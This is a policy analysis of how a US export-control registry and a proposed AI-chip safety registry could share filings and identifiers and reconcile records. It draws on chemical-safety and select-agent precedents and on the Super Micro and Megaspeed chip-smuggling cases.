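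CISA proposed its detailed rule in April 2024, then moved its target for a final version from October 2025 to May 2026. The reporting duty could not begin without that rule, so the exemption had not saved any company a filing by the end of 2025. An official who wants to copy the exemption should first check whether the final rule is in force and which agencies have signed agreements with CISA, because the exemption doesn't apply without a signed agreement.

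The comparison with chips is also imperfect. Two reports about one cyberattack describe much the same facts, but an export report and a stock count describe different things, as the 1,500 shipped chips and the increase of 1,000 show. An exemption for similar information would therefore cover fewer chip filings than cyber filings. The order of the department's work is a more useful precedent. The department counted the requirements and compared their definitions before it proposed a form.

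### One form for both authorities

With a joint form, the company would send one document to a shared system, and each authority would read the parts it needed. The form could have a monthly section on exports and a longer section on installed chips and training every third month. The company that ships its own chips would then make 12 submissions and answer questions four times, for 16 filings instead of 20. It would also enter product names, TPP and parent companies only once.

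A single form would fail whenever the exporter and the operator were different companies. An exporter such as a server maker knows what it shipped but not which training run will use the chips. The operator has that information but may not know the exporter's transaction details. The two companies would have to either file separate parts, which recreates two forms, or share commercial secrets.

A joint form also exposes both authorities to the same legal risk. As BIS noted in its proposal, nobody has to answer a federal collection of information covered by the Paperwork Reduction Act, or face a penalty for ignoring it, unless it displays a valid control number from the White House budget office. If the approval for a joint form lapsed, both authorities could lose the power to punish companies that failed to file, whereas a lapse on a separate form would affect only the authority using it.

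The authorities would also need each other's consent to change the form. BIS might want to add a field within days of discovering a smuggling route, while the safety regulator was still consulting companies about its own section. Giving each section its own approval and version number would reduce this problem, but the single form would then be little more than two forms with a shared cover page.

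### One filing that both accept

Under this remedy, a company files with one authority, and the other accepts that filing as meeting its own requirement. This could eliminate more filings than any other remedy. If BIS accepted the quarterly safety report in place of the monthly export report, the company that ships its own chips would make 8 filings a year instead of 20.

That saving would delay BIS's information. BIS would learn of a shipment made on 1 January by 15 April, 104 days later, instead of by the start of February. A smuggler could move the chips several times before then. A safety regulator couldn't rely on the monthly reports either, because they cover only new shipments to Malaysia. It would miss the chips at the Virginia site and those already installed in Malaysia, which together make up about 60,000 of the company's 66,000 chips.

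A company could also rely on the exemption in good faith and turn out to be wrong. Suppose it files only with BIS, and 30 days after the safety regulator's deadline, the regulator decides that the information was not similar enough. At the maximum fine in S. 5616, $1 million a day, the company could owe $30 million for a report that the government already had. A careful company would therefore file with both agencies, and the exemption would not reduce its reporting.

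The authorities can prevent this by publishing a list of the exact fields each accepts from the other, instead of leaving companies to judge what is similar. They should also agree to use the date the first authority receives a filing to decide whether it is on time, and to give the company a fixed period after a rejection to supply anything missing.

The second authority must also receive the filing. IAPS suggested that BIS set criteria for sharing reports and tag groups of them for particular recipients, or even act as a clearing house that sorts safety information for others. IAPS wanted to spread warnings, but BIS could use the same tags to send a company's customer log or product details to the other authority without a second request. Customer logs and product details are the best candidates for mutual acceptance because one answer can serve both purposes, while monthly shipments and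 training plans are poor candidates.

### Separate filings with shared dates and fields

The two authorities could also keep separate reports but agree on how companies fill them in. Both would use the same company identifiers, count individual chips, and take product details from the same list. The company would still make 20 filings, but it could prepare them from one internal record.

The registries need to align the dates on which their reporting periods end, but not their filing deadlines. Under the export rule, a company that ships chips on Monday 30 November 2026 must report them on Tuesday 1 December. A safety regulator that copied that deadline would give a company one day to count 60,000 chips and describe its training runs. It should instead ask for the company's position as of the last day of the quarter and allow two weeks to report it, as BIS's 2024 timetable would have done.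 The export reports for January, February and March would then cover the same period as the first-quarter safety report.

Separate filings can still contradict each other. Suppose the company reports to BIS on 1 April that it shipped 500 chips in March. Ten days later it finds that a pallet of 64 never left the warehouse. It uses the correct figure of 436 in its 15 April safety report, but BIS still has the old one. The company has now signed two contradictory statements, and to an investigator, 64 chips appear to have vanished on the way to Malaysia.

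A joint rule on corrections would deal with most such cases. A company that corrected one report would send the same notice to both authorities, with the reason and the transaction number. The 2024 proposal gave companies 14 days to revise an incomplete filing after BIS notified them. The authorities could similarly agree not to penalise an honest mistake that a company reports within 14 days of finding it. They would still punish deliberate falsehoods, and they should inspect any company whose repeated corrections always reduced the number of missing chips.

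This remedy is the best starting point for the United States, even though it removes no filings. It works when the exporter and the operator are different companies, and neither authority has to wait for the other's report or give up its own deadline. Mutual acceptance of customer logs could follow once both authorities had used the same definitions for a year and had seen how often the answers matched. A joint form makes sense only for companies that both export and operate their own chips, and only if enough of them want one to justify maintaining it.

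## Finding what falls between the two registries

When two agencies collect the same fact, they can compare their records and notice when something is wrong. Eliminating duplicate reports removes that check. Two registries can also miss chips that a single registry of all chips would include, because each office can assume that anything outside its own definitions is the other's responsibility.

A supervisor, such as an inspector general or a congressional auditor, can look for these gaps by comparing records. Most of the gaps can arise without anyone breaking a rule.

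### The kinds of gap

Some holders have too few chips at any one site to have to register, but many in total. Suppose three subsidiaries of one American group each hold 40,000 H100s in different states. Measured in dense 16-bit arithmetic, each site's computing power is well below the cluster threshold in S. 5616, but the group's total is above it. BIS has no export record of the chips because none has left the country. A restricted company that rents from several unrelated cloud providers can likewise have more computing power than any one provider knows about.

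To find holders that fall between the two registries, the supervisor has to add up chips by ultimate parent instead of by site or provider. That requires some data on holdings below the thresholds. The agencies could ask smaller holders, starting at perhaps a tenth of the cluster threshold, for a short entry with their name, parent and number of chips.

Chips can also drop out of the records when an owner sells them. Suppose a registered data center starts a quarter with 30,000 chips, receives 1,500, scraps 100 and sells 2,000. It should end with 29,400, which an auditor can check from the data center's own reports. The 2,000 sold chips should appear in another holder's purchases or in BIS's export records. If they appear in neither, the buyer may be below the thresholds, or the chips may have left the country without a record. Matching sales against purchases and exports gives an investigator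 a list of chips with no recorded holder. The match would be exact only if both registries recorded serial numbers, and the monthly export report has no field for them.

A customer may appear under different company names in the two registries, often for innocent reasons. GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, gives several from the chemical industry: different employees fill in the forms, they draw a site's boundaries differently, or the company reorganises between reports. A search for a parent company's name can also miss its subsidiaries. Of the seven companies BIS put on a trade blacklist in November 2026, NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* identifies Speedmatrix as a subsidiary of the cloud company Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions as a unit of the Chinese group Alibaba. The supervisor should compare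 addresses, company registration numbers and ultimate parents, and use names only as a further clue.

A data center in Virginia can open with only American customers and later rent chips to a company with a Chinese parent. The building, chips and operator stay the same, so the stock count doesn't change and nobody files an export report. Someone could find the new customer by comparing the data center's customer log with the countries and companies that BIS restricts, but they would have to repeat the comparison whenever either changes. If the November 2026 rule doesn't cover rentals inside the United States, BIS may not be able to act on even a correct match, and better records would not fix that gap in the law.

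Finally, both agencies may have a site on file while each assumes that the other is examining it. Comparing chip counts won't reveal this, since the counts may agree. The supervisor needs to know when each agency last inspected the site, questioned its operator or checked its figures, and should look for large sites with no recent date from either agency.

### The fertilizer plant in West, Texas

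The best-documented parallel comes from chemical safety. On 17 April 2013, about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertilizer exploded during a fire at a storage plant in the town of West, Texas. The explosion killed at least 14 people and injured more than 200, according to GAO.

Some authorities had records of the plant. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers* says the company reported 110,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia and 270 tons of ammonium nitrate to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the state of Texas in 2012. GAO says the ammonium nitrate figure came from an emergency-planning form that the company filed with the state, and that EPA's accident-prevention program did not cover that chemical.

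The company had filed nothing with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which ran a separate program to protect chemical plants from terrorists. In *West Fertilizer, Off the Grid* (2014), the record of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, lawmakers from both parties said DHS had not known the plant existed.

It is less certain that the company broke DHS's rules. A plant had to report this kind of fertilizer if it held 2,000 pounds or more in transportable containers. The West plant held about 270 times as much in total, but DHS officials told GAO that they didn't know how the plant had stored it and had not visited after the explosion.

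A filing might not have prevented the disaster either, because the DHS program dealt with terrorism and the hearing's chairman said the explosion was most likely not an attack. But Representative Bennie Thompson argued that sharing the plant's information with local firefighters could have reduced the deaths and damage. The case is good evidence that a dangerous site can be in one government file and missing from another, but we can learn little from it about what closing the gap would have achieved.

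### What matching the lists found

DHS had already tried several times to find missing plants, beginning in 2008, as the official in charge of the program told Congress (Wulf 2013, *Statement for the Record*). DHS had limited access to EPA's data that year, but the two agencies classified plants so differently that comparing their records was slow. DHS found a small number of missing plants and dropped several of the methods because they took too much staff time.

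After the explosion, EPA and DHS sent updated lists to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which scored possible matches by plant name, address, coordinates, EPA identification number and owner. The laboratory finished the first round in June 2013 and gave DHS the names of plants that seemed to have filed with only one agency. DHS then compared its list with those of other federal agencies and the states. By July 2015 it had reported about 1,000 more plants that should have filed, according to Anderson (2019), in *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)*. About 36,800 plants had filed by January 2015, so matching added nearly 3 percent.

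DHS could not use EPA's list to find every site with ammonium nitrate, because EPA's program did not cover that chemical. But EPA had the West plant on file, and the plant also held ammonia, which DHS regulated too. Comparing sites might therefore have found the plant, even though comparing ammonium nitrate records could not. The chip registries should likewise match sites first, then compare what the sites hold.

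GAO also compared lists itself. In Texas, two state lists and DHS's list together contained 189 sites with ammonium nitrate, of which 52 had filed with DHS and only 17 were on all three lists. Many of the sites that hadn't filed with DHS may not have been required to. When DHS wrote to 106 Texas sites after comparing its list with the state's, many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or didn't meet the reporting criteria. An unmatched record is a reason to make inquiries, and the agency needs staff to read the replies.

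GAO's comparison of DHS filings with customs data is the closest parallel to matching export records with a register of sites. GAO found 205 importers and 81 exporters of ammonium nitrate products in fiscal year 2013. Only eight had filed with DHS. About 100 had traded a form of the chemical that might have required a report, though GAO could not tell how many were exempt.

Two lists can even suggest how many sites are on neither. Alabama's state list had 57 sites and DHS's had 71, with 37 on both. DHS had thus found 37 of the state's 57 sites, or 65 percent. If it had found the same share of all sites, the total would be:

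**57 × 71 ÷ 37 ≈ 109**

The two lists together contained 91 different sites, so about 18 would be missing from both. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture. GAO did not make this estimate, and the Alabama lists fit the method's assumptions badly. The two programs had different reporting rules, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. A company that files one form is also more likely to file the other, which makes the estimate too low. A chip supervisor could get a better estimate by using only data centers that both registries are supposed to include.

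Despite these efforts, a later GAO report found that the chemical programs still had not identified which plants fell under more than one of them.

An agency also cannot learn from matching whether an entry is true. DHS had asked plants to calculate how far a toxic cloud could spread and cause serious harm. GAO recalculated a sample of the answers and, as Anderson recounts, estimated that more than 2,700 plants on DHS's list had reported the wrong distance.

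### The Super Micro indictment

False entries are a greater danger with AI chips because smugglers have a reason to make the records agree. In March 2026, federal prosecutors indicted three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) identifies one of them as a Super Micro co-founder. The research group Epoch AI puts the alleged diversion at $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips, sold to a pass-through company that sent the servers on to China.

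*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the men allegedly deceived inspectors. According to the indictment, they replaced servers that had already gone to China with replicas that didn't work but carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. Prosecutors also allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

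If the accusations are true, a second registry based on the same company's reports would have contained the same false count. The two records would have matched, so officials might have trusted the number more.

A second registry would have helped only if it had drawn on information from another source. A power company's meter, for example, would show far less electricity use for a room of replicas than for the same number of working servers. A low reading could mean that real chips were idle, so it would justify a closer inspection but not prove fraud. The safety regulator would also need a way to obtain meter readings from abroad, and no American reporting duty on data-center owners would guarantee that.

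### Megaspeed

Journalists raised suspicion about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia, by comparing records. Thairath Online reports that Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to count about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, that Megaspeed had imported since its founding in 2023. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported.

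The difference might have an innocent explanation. The customs total covers two countries, chips can wait in a warehouse, and a company can place its chips in another operator's building. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. The claims in the two cases have different standing:

| Claim | Source | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three men used replica servers to hide smuggling | Prosecutors in the Super Micro case | Criminal accusation |
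| Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips | Bloomberg, from customs data | Journalists' count of trade records |
| Megaspeed's sites held far fewer chips than it imported | Bloomberg | Reported discrepancy |
| Megaspeed poses a "significant risk" of diversion | BIS | Official judgement of risk |
| Megaspeed smuggled chips to China | Subject of a US criminal investigation | No charge; the company denies wrongdoing |

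Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* quotes the BIS notice, which refers to companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS could therefore list a company without establishing that it had diverted anything. Alibaba called the listing of its own unit "erroneous".

Bloomberg compared the number of chips shipped with the number installed. An export registry would hold the first figure and a safety registry the second, so together they could have revealed the difference earlier. But the safety regulator would have needed authority over the Malaysian sites of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and would have relied on Megaspeed's own count. A customer log would have added little at the time. Thairath Online notes that Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba when US rules still allowed such rentals outside China, so Alibaba's name in the log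 would not have indicated a violation.

The US government also suspected Megaspeed well before it acted. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating in 2024, according to a joint statement summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list. BIS did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, about 18 months after the request. In the meantime, Nvidia's list did not bind other sellers.

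Responsibility for the case moved during those months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Commerce agents investigated until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department took over in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the delay on Commerce, which he said "had the pen", according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Nobody has shown that each department was waiting for the other. Still, unlike another list of chips, a dated record of who had to make the next decision would have exposed the delay.

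Sellers' checks may have been weak too. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Bessent asked publicly whether Nvidia knew its client and had made a real effort to prevent leakage. Such checks are harder because Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through intermediaries. Trade records can reveal some diversion after the sale. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, around half a percent of the amount alleged in the Super Micro case. C4ADS thinks its figure is almost certainly too low, partly because it could count only chips that the documents named.

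Neither case strongly supports a second registry that relies on the same companies' statements. The Megaspeed case does support comparing imports with installed chips, as long as someone other than the importer counts the chips.

### What location checks add

A location check compares a record with the chips' actual location. Avellar and Grunewald describe six methods that governments could introduce within about a year and rate how effective each would be.

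| Method | Rating | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | Low | An auditor follows a sample of chips through sales and shipping papers | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Inspectors compare chips with the serial numbers on file | Cost; replicas and false labels |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Inspectors watch the site remotely | Staged or AI-generated video |
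| Guided video tour | Medium | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor directs | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Random return request | High | The holder sends a chosen chip to a US embassy or similar office within a day or two | Swapped serial numbers |
| Response-time check | High | A trusted server times the chip's reply | Works only when the chip is installed and connected |

The ratings are judgements, and Avellar and Grunewald describe return requests and response-time checks as new to export control. The alleged replicas also show that labels can fool an inspector who reads nothing else. The paper recommends testing whether machines work and, for stronger proof, checking a running chip's identity with its built-in secret key.

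Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors pick *n* at random, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is about:

**1 − (1 − f)^n**

If 10 percent of a site's chips are missing, checking 30 at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site should have 5,000 chips or 50,000. If 1 percent are missing, checking 30 gives only a 26 percent chance, and reaching 95 percent takes about 300 checks. A small sample can therefore detect large diversions but will probably miss the theft of a few chips. Sampling should not disrupt a data center much either. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips in which the operator already replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults.

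Inspectors need a list of the chips that should be at the site they are inspecting. BIS's shipment records don't provide one, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that the agency's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. A safety registry with serial numbers could provide that list. This is a stronger reason for a second registry than the hope that comparing two sets of company reports will reveal false reporting, because inspectors would check the list against the actual chips.

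The response-time check works because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal had at most 2.5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip must be within 750 kilometres. That rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply after 30 milliseconds proves only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometres, an area that includes much of China, so the method needs servers close to the data centers. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the servers.

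Sources disagree about how easily someone could cheat. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, an opinion article supporting the Chip Security Act, argues that attackers can only add delay, which attracts attention by enlarging the area where the chip could be. Avellar and Grunewald warn that attackers can also shorten the delay with fast private connections, and could take over one of the servers. Dorsey is right about the physical limit: no connection can make a chip 2,600 kilometres away reply within 5 milliseconds. But an agency that assumed ordinary internet speeds would draw a circle with a radius under 750 kilometres, and a faster connection could make a chip outside that circle appear to be inside it. The agency should use the physical limit and accept the larger circle. Even then, the result is unreliable if an attacker controls the server or has copied the chip's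 key.

A response-time check also cannot find chips that someone diverts during shipping or storage, or identify who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia gives the same result whether its user is a local university or a restricted company, so customer logs remain necessary.

Unregistered sites are even harder to find because inspectors have no list to start from. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency's heavy reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s. The agency later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. For chips, that information could include customs data, electricity use and tips from employees.

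Nvidia is developing response-time software for its Blackwell chips, and Lau and colleagues report that the company will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Unless a rule requires Nvidia to report failed checks, BIS and a safety regulator could each assume that Nvidia or the other agency was handling them.

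## Linking the two registries

BIS would have to add serial numbers to its monthly export report before an investigator could follow a chip from an export record to a data center. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that would record each chip's chain of custody and check its buyers, so that governments could halt dangerous training runs. Two American agencies could start with just three identifiers and five kinds of event.

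### Identifiers and events

The first identifier is a chip number, which the maker assigns to each packaged chip and never reuses. The number should end in a check digit, calculated from the other digits, so that the form rejects most typing errors. Without a check digit, if clerks at each registry mistype one number in 200, about 1 percent of chips will fail to match, causing about 100 false alarms in a shipment of 10,000.

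The second is a site number, which belongs to a building and stays the same when the building is sold. The third identifies the company. Banks already use a suitable code, the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier, whose public record can include a company's direct and ultimate parents. But the record counts only parents that consolidate the company's accounts, so it can miss an investor who controls a company without owning most of it. The registries would need their own dated entries showing who controls each company.

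| Event | Who enters it | Who confirms it | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | Chip maker | Buyer | Chip numbers, product, buyer |
| Transfer to a new holder or site | Sender | Recipient | Chip numbers, both companies, both sites |
| Installation | Data-center operator | Inspectors, by sampling | Chip numbers, site, server |
| Rental above a threshold | Data-center operator | Customer | Customer, model and number of chips, site, start and end dates |
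| Retirement | Last holder | Recycler or maker | Chip numbers, reason |

Rental entries give a quantity instead of chip numbers because a cloud provider can move a customer's work between chips from hour to hour. The rental threshold should be well below BIS's limit of 12 million TPP, since a customer can stay under that limit at each of several providers. If the threshold were a tenth of the limit, a provider would log every customer renting 76 or more H100s.

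Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. A company that makes a mistake adds a dated correction, so an auditor can see what each agency knew and when.

Matching then takes four steps:

1. Software pairs each shipped chip with a receipt and then with an installation, using the chip number.
2. It looks for near matches among the rest, such as two swapped digits in the same shipment, and passes them to a clerk.
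3. It groups the remaining chips by shipment, because 64 missing chips from one pallet suggest a different cause from 64 scattered across a year's deliveries.
4. If a chip still has no receipt after a fixed period, say 30 days, the software opens a case and assigns it to a named official.

The last company to confirm that it had the chip should have to explain first. If it can't within 15 days, the case should go to BIS if the chip has left the country or was due to leave, and otherwise to the safety regulator. The case file should show who must act next and by what date.

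### Tracing 600 missing chips

Suppose a server maker reports that it shipped 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers to an American-owned data center in Malaysia in the first quarter of 2027. On 31 March the operator reports 9,400 installed. The missing 600 chips would fill 75 servers. An official starts with the explanations that are easiest to check.

| Explanation | Chips | Evidence from outside the company | Still missing |
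|---|---|---|---|
| In transit on 31 March | 240 | Carrier's records | 360 |
| In the site's storeroom | 160 | Inspector tests a sample | 200 |
| Faulty and returned | 64 | Maker confirms receipt | 136 |
| Never left the server maker's warehouse | 40 | Freight company's loading list | 96 |
| Operator entered other chips' numbers twice | 16 | Inspector reads the numbers from the running chips | 80 |
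| Sent on to an affiliate in Thailand | 80 | None | 80 |

The operator has an invoice for the last 80 chips, but the affiliate has not confirmed receiving them. Under the November 2026 rule, the move to Thailand should have produced either a licence application or a monthly report, and BIS has neither. The official therefore leaves the 80 chips unexplained and sends the case to BIS.

Those 80 chips have a combined TPP of about 1.3 million, too little to interest a safety regulator. BIS has more reason to pursue them, because a smuggler could take 80 chips from each of many shipments.

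Comparing only the totals could have missed the problem. If the operator had moved 600 older H100s from another site into the empty racks, it could truthfully have reported 10,000 installed. Checking the chip numbers would still reveal that 600 of the shipped chips had never been installed and that 600 others came from elsewhere. The inspector in the example tests chips and reads their numbers electronically because smugglers can copy labels, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

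Laboratory records suggest that missing stock often has an ordinary explanation. CDC's *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins* counts 28 reports of possible losses of dangerous pathogens between February 2003 and the end of 2006. In 12 of them, part of a shipment had never been sent. In another 10, a laboratory couldn't account for some vials, and investigators blamed poor record-keeping, though five of those cases also involved apparent violations of the rules. Chips are easier to resell than anthrax, so diversion would probably explain a larger share of missing chips.

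### The Federal Select Agent Program

Those reports went to the Federal Select Agent Program, the closest American precedent for two linked registries. The program registers laboratories that possess, use or transfer "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely harm people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), covers threats to people, such as Ebola virus. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), covers threats to animals and plants, such as foot-and-mouth virus. Both agencies cover "overlap agents" that threaten people and animals, such as the anthrax bacterium. The program's *About Us* page lists 63 agents and toxins, and 230 registered entities in 2024, 84 percent of them registered with CDC.

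The program at first covered only transfers. In 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order, Congress passed a law under which CDC registered laboratories that transferred select agents. A laboratory that kept anthrax but never shipped it did not have to register. In 2002, after the previous year's anthrax attacks killed five people, Congress extended registration to possession and use and gave USDA similar powers. BIS's export reports resemble the 1996 register because they track shipments, while a safety registry of installed chips would resemble the 2002 register.

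The 2002 statute, now in the U.S. Code, told the two departments to sign an agreement on overlap agents and put it into effect within 180 days. The agreement had to create a single registration system with these steps:

- A laboratory fills in one form with everything that both programs require, and sends it to whichever agency it prefers.
- That agency promptly gives the other a copy.
- The first agency obtains the other's agreement that the laboratory meets the other program's requirements.
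- Both agencies enter the registration in their own national databases. If the first agency refuses it, it tells the other.

Until the single system worked, laboratories had to register twice, so any delay burdened them more than it burdened the agencies. The statute also called for procedures to share inspections and enforcement, and for joint regulations within 18 months of the system's start.

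About 190,000 facilities were to receive a form in 2002 meant to identify laboratories that held select agents, according to *Required Notification of Possession/Non-Possession of Select Agents Deadline*, a notice from the biotechnology trade association BIO. Federal Select Agent Program (2023) reports 521 registered entities at the end of 2003, or one for every 365 facilities on the mailing list. A chip registry could start from the customer records of a few vendors and would receive far fewer irrelevant replies.

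According to HHS, the agencies later shared one web-based system, the National Select Agent Registry, which had a separate interface for CDC staff. An electronic system called eFSAP then replaced it. The Federal Select Agent Program's *What is eFSAP?* calls eFSAP the first two-way portal open to both officials and laboratories.

A chip registry could copy the order of steps in the transfer form. The recipient fills in the first part, and the sender can complete the second part only after one or both agencies approve the transfer (Federal Select Agent Program, 2017). This prevents a sender from reporting a transfer to a laboratory that hasn't asked for the pathogen. Prior approval would be too slow for ordinary chip sales, though. The program approved 229 transfers in 2021, while a single chip order can include thousands of items. A chip registry could still have the recipient file first,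 but require approval only where BIS already requires a licence.

### What auditors found lacking

The statute's deadline did not produce a working link between the agencies. *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Select Agent or Toxin Regulations*, an early audit by the Agriculture Department's inspector general, found that APHIS had no access to CDC's database and no registry of its own. When officials later reconciled the records, they found three unlawful holders. That is few compared with several hundred registered entities, but even one unlawful holder of a dangerous pathogen could cause a disaster.

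Another audit is even closer to the chip problem because it involves a safety registry and the Commerce Department's export controls. USDA OIG visited 10 laboratories on APHIS's safety registry and found that one, a private research facility, had twice exported highly pathogenic avian influenza to Hong Kong without the required Commerce licence. APHIS officials said their department had no authority over exports, and they had not coordinated with Commerce on licensing select agents. If APHIS had sent Commerce a list of laboratories with controlled pathogens, Commerce could at least have warned those laboratories about the licence requirement.

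By 2017 the two halves of the program, CDC and APHIS, shared forms and a database but still planned separately. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found no joint mission statement, strategic plan or workforce plan. CDC measured its performance partly by laboratory infections and the speed of its inspection reports, while APHIS counted thefts, losses and releases. In 2015 the agencies had agreed that CDC would lead inspections of USDA-owned laboratories to avoid a conflict of interest, but APHIS later led at least three because its officials had overlooked the change.

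Laboratories also complained to GAO about inspectors' slow reviews of records to make sure that nicknames such as "Rob" matched registered names such as "Robert". A personal identifier would make this work unnecessary. Experts told GAO that counting vials did little to prevent theft, since a thief could take a small sample, grow more, and leave the count unchanged. Chips can't be multiplied this way, so counts are better evidence of whether any have been stolen.

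Approvals caused delays too. Major changes to a registration could take a year or more, and one laboratory said it had lost a grant while it waited. A chip registry can avoid much of this delay if companies report events without waiting for an official to approve each one.

In response to GAO's findings, CDC and APHIS wrote a joint procedure for inspections, and their program directors began to meet every two weeks to schedule them. GAO now lists all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. Sharing one database, eFSAP, spared the agencies from reconciling two copies. But USDA OIG's *Controls Over Select Agents* (2021) found that eFSAP did not always contain accurate and complete information, 19 years after Congress ordered the agencies to link their records. USDA OIG recommended that the staff who manage each laboratory's file, and their supervisors, check the entries periodically.

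The program reports no confirmed theft from a registered entity since 2003. That is encouraging, but it can't show how much the shared record contributed, because the same laws also brought in background checks, security rules and inspections.

### Three ways to connect the data

In the first design, both agencies use one database but have different access rights. A company enters each event once. A BIS official might see shipments, owners and customers, while a safety official might see chips, sites and training runs. In the second, each agency keeps its own database, and they regularly exchange agreed fields using common identifiers. In the third, one agency asks the other whether it has a particular chip, site or customer on file, and receives only "match" or "no match".

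| | One database | Two databases | Match queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest | Two systems and a regular exchange | Two systems, special software and manual follow-up |
| Accuracy | One copy of each fact | Copies can differ between exchanges | A typing error looks like a missing chip |
| Secrecy between agencies | Depends on access settings | Each sees only the agreed fields | Each learns only the answer |
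| Harm of a breach | Attacker may get everything | Attacker gets one agency's data and the exchanged fields | Attacker gets one agency's data |

Storage would be a minor cost in any of them. A million chips with five events each would produce five million entries, which an ordinary computer can hold. Staff cost much more. For comparison, CDC and APHIS together had about $26.5 million in fiscal year 2016 to oversee 276 registered laboratories, or about $96,000 per laboratory. That money also paid for inspections and approvals, so it overstates what a database alone would cost.

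A breach would do serious harm. The full record would show where the largest clusters are, who rents them and when new chips will arrive, and thieves, competitors and foreign intelligence services could use that information. The Select Agent Program keeps the locations of its laboratories from the public. *Freedom Of Information Act* (National Select Agent Registry, 2010) explains that the 2002 law bars federal agencies from releasing registration and transfer documents in response to public requests. That keeps the documents from a journalist or competitor who files a request, but not from a hacker. A company's account of how it protects its model weights should therefore stay out of the linked system, since BIS doesn't need it to trace chips.

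Match queries disclose the least, but they are harder to build than they look. Comparing hashes of the chip numbers would not keep the numbers secret. A hash is a calculation that turns any number into a fixed code and is usually hard to reverse, but chip numbers follow a pattern, so a computer can try every possible one. If there are 10 billion possible numbers and the computer tests a billion a second, it can hash all of them in 10 seconds and look up the originals. The agencies would need private set intersection, a cryptographic method in which two parties learn which entries their lists have in common and nothing about the rest. They would also have to limit the number of queries, because an agency that can ask about every chip at every site can reconstruct the other's list.

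In the example, match queries would return 9,400 matches and 600 failures. The official would not know that 160 of the 600 unmatched chips were in a storeroom or that 16 had the wrong numbers. Somebody would have to open both agencies' files on the 600 to find this out, so match queries work best as a first step.

The same principle can protect information about how companies use their chips. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be being used for an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

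For the United States, two databases with common identifiers are the best choice for chips and sites. BIS already has its own records, and a fault or breach in one system would leave the other working. The agencies can exchange chip numbers, sites and dates every month and open a full file only when a case requires it. Customer names are more sensitive, so the agencies should use match queries to compare BIS's restricted companies with the operators' rental entries. A single database would be cheaper and more accurate, and would make sense if Congress gave both jobs to one agency.

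### What the law allows the agencies to share

Current law makes it easier for BIS to receive information than to share it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS must withhold licence applications and required reports from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. The act requires all federal agencies to give information relevant to export enforcement to the agencies that enforce export controls, subject to protections for intelligence and law-enforcement sources. An agency without enforcement powers under the act can receive licensing or enforcement information only case by case, after a finding that sharing it is in the national interest.

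A safety regulator might therefore have to tell BIS about the 80 missing chips but could not count on receiving BIS's shipment records every month. It is less clear how that limit would apply if the regulator, like BIS, were part of the Commerce Department, as most current bills propose.

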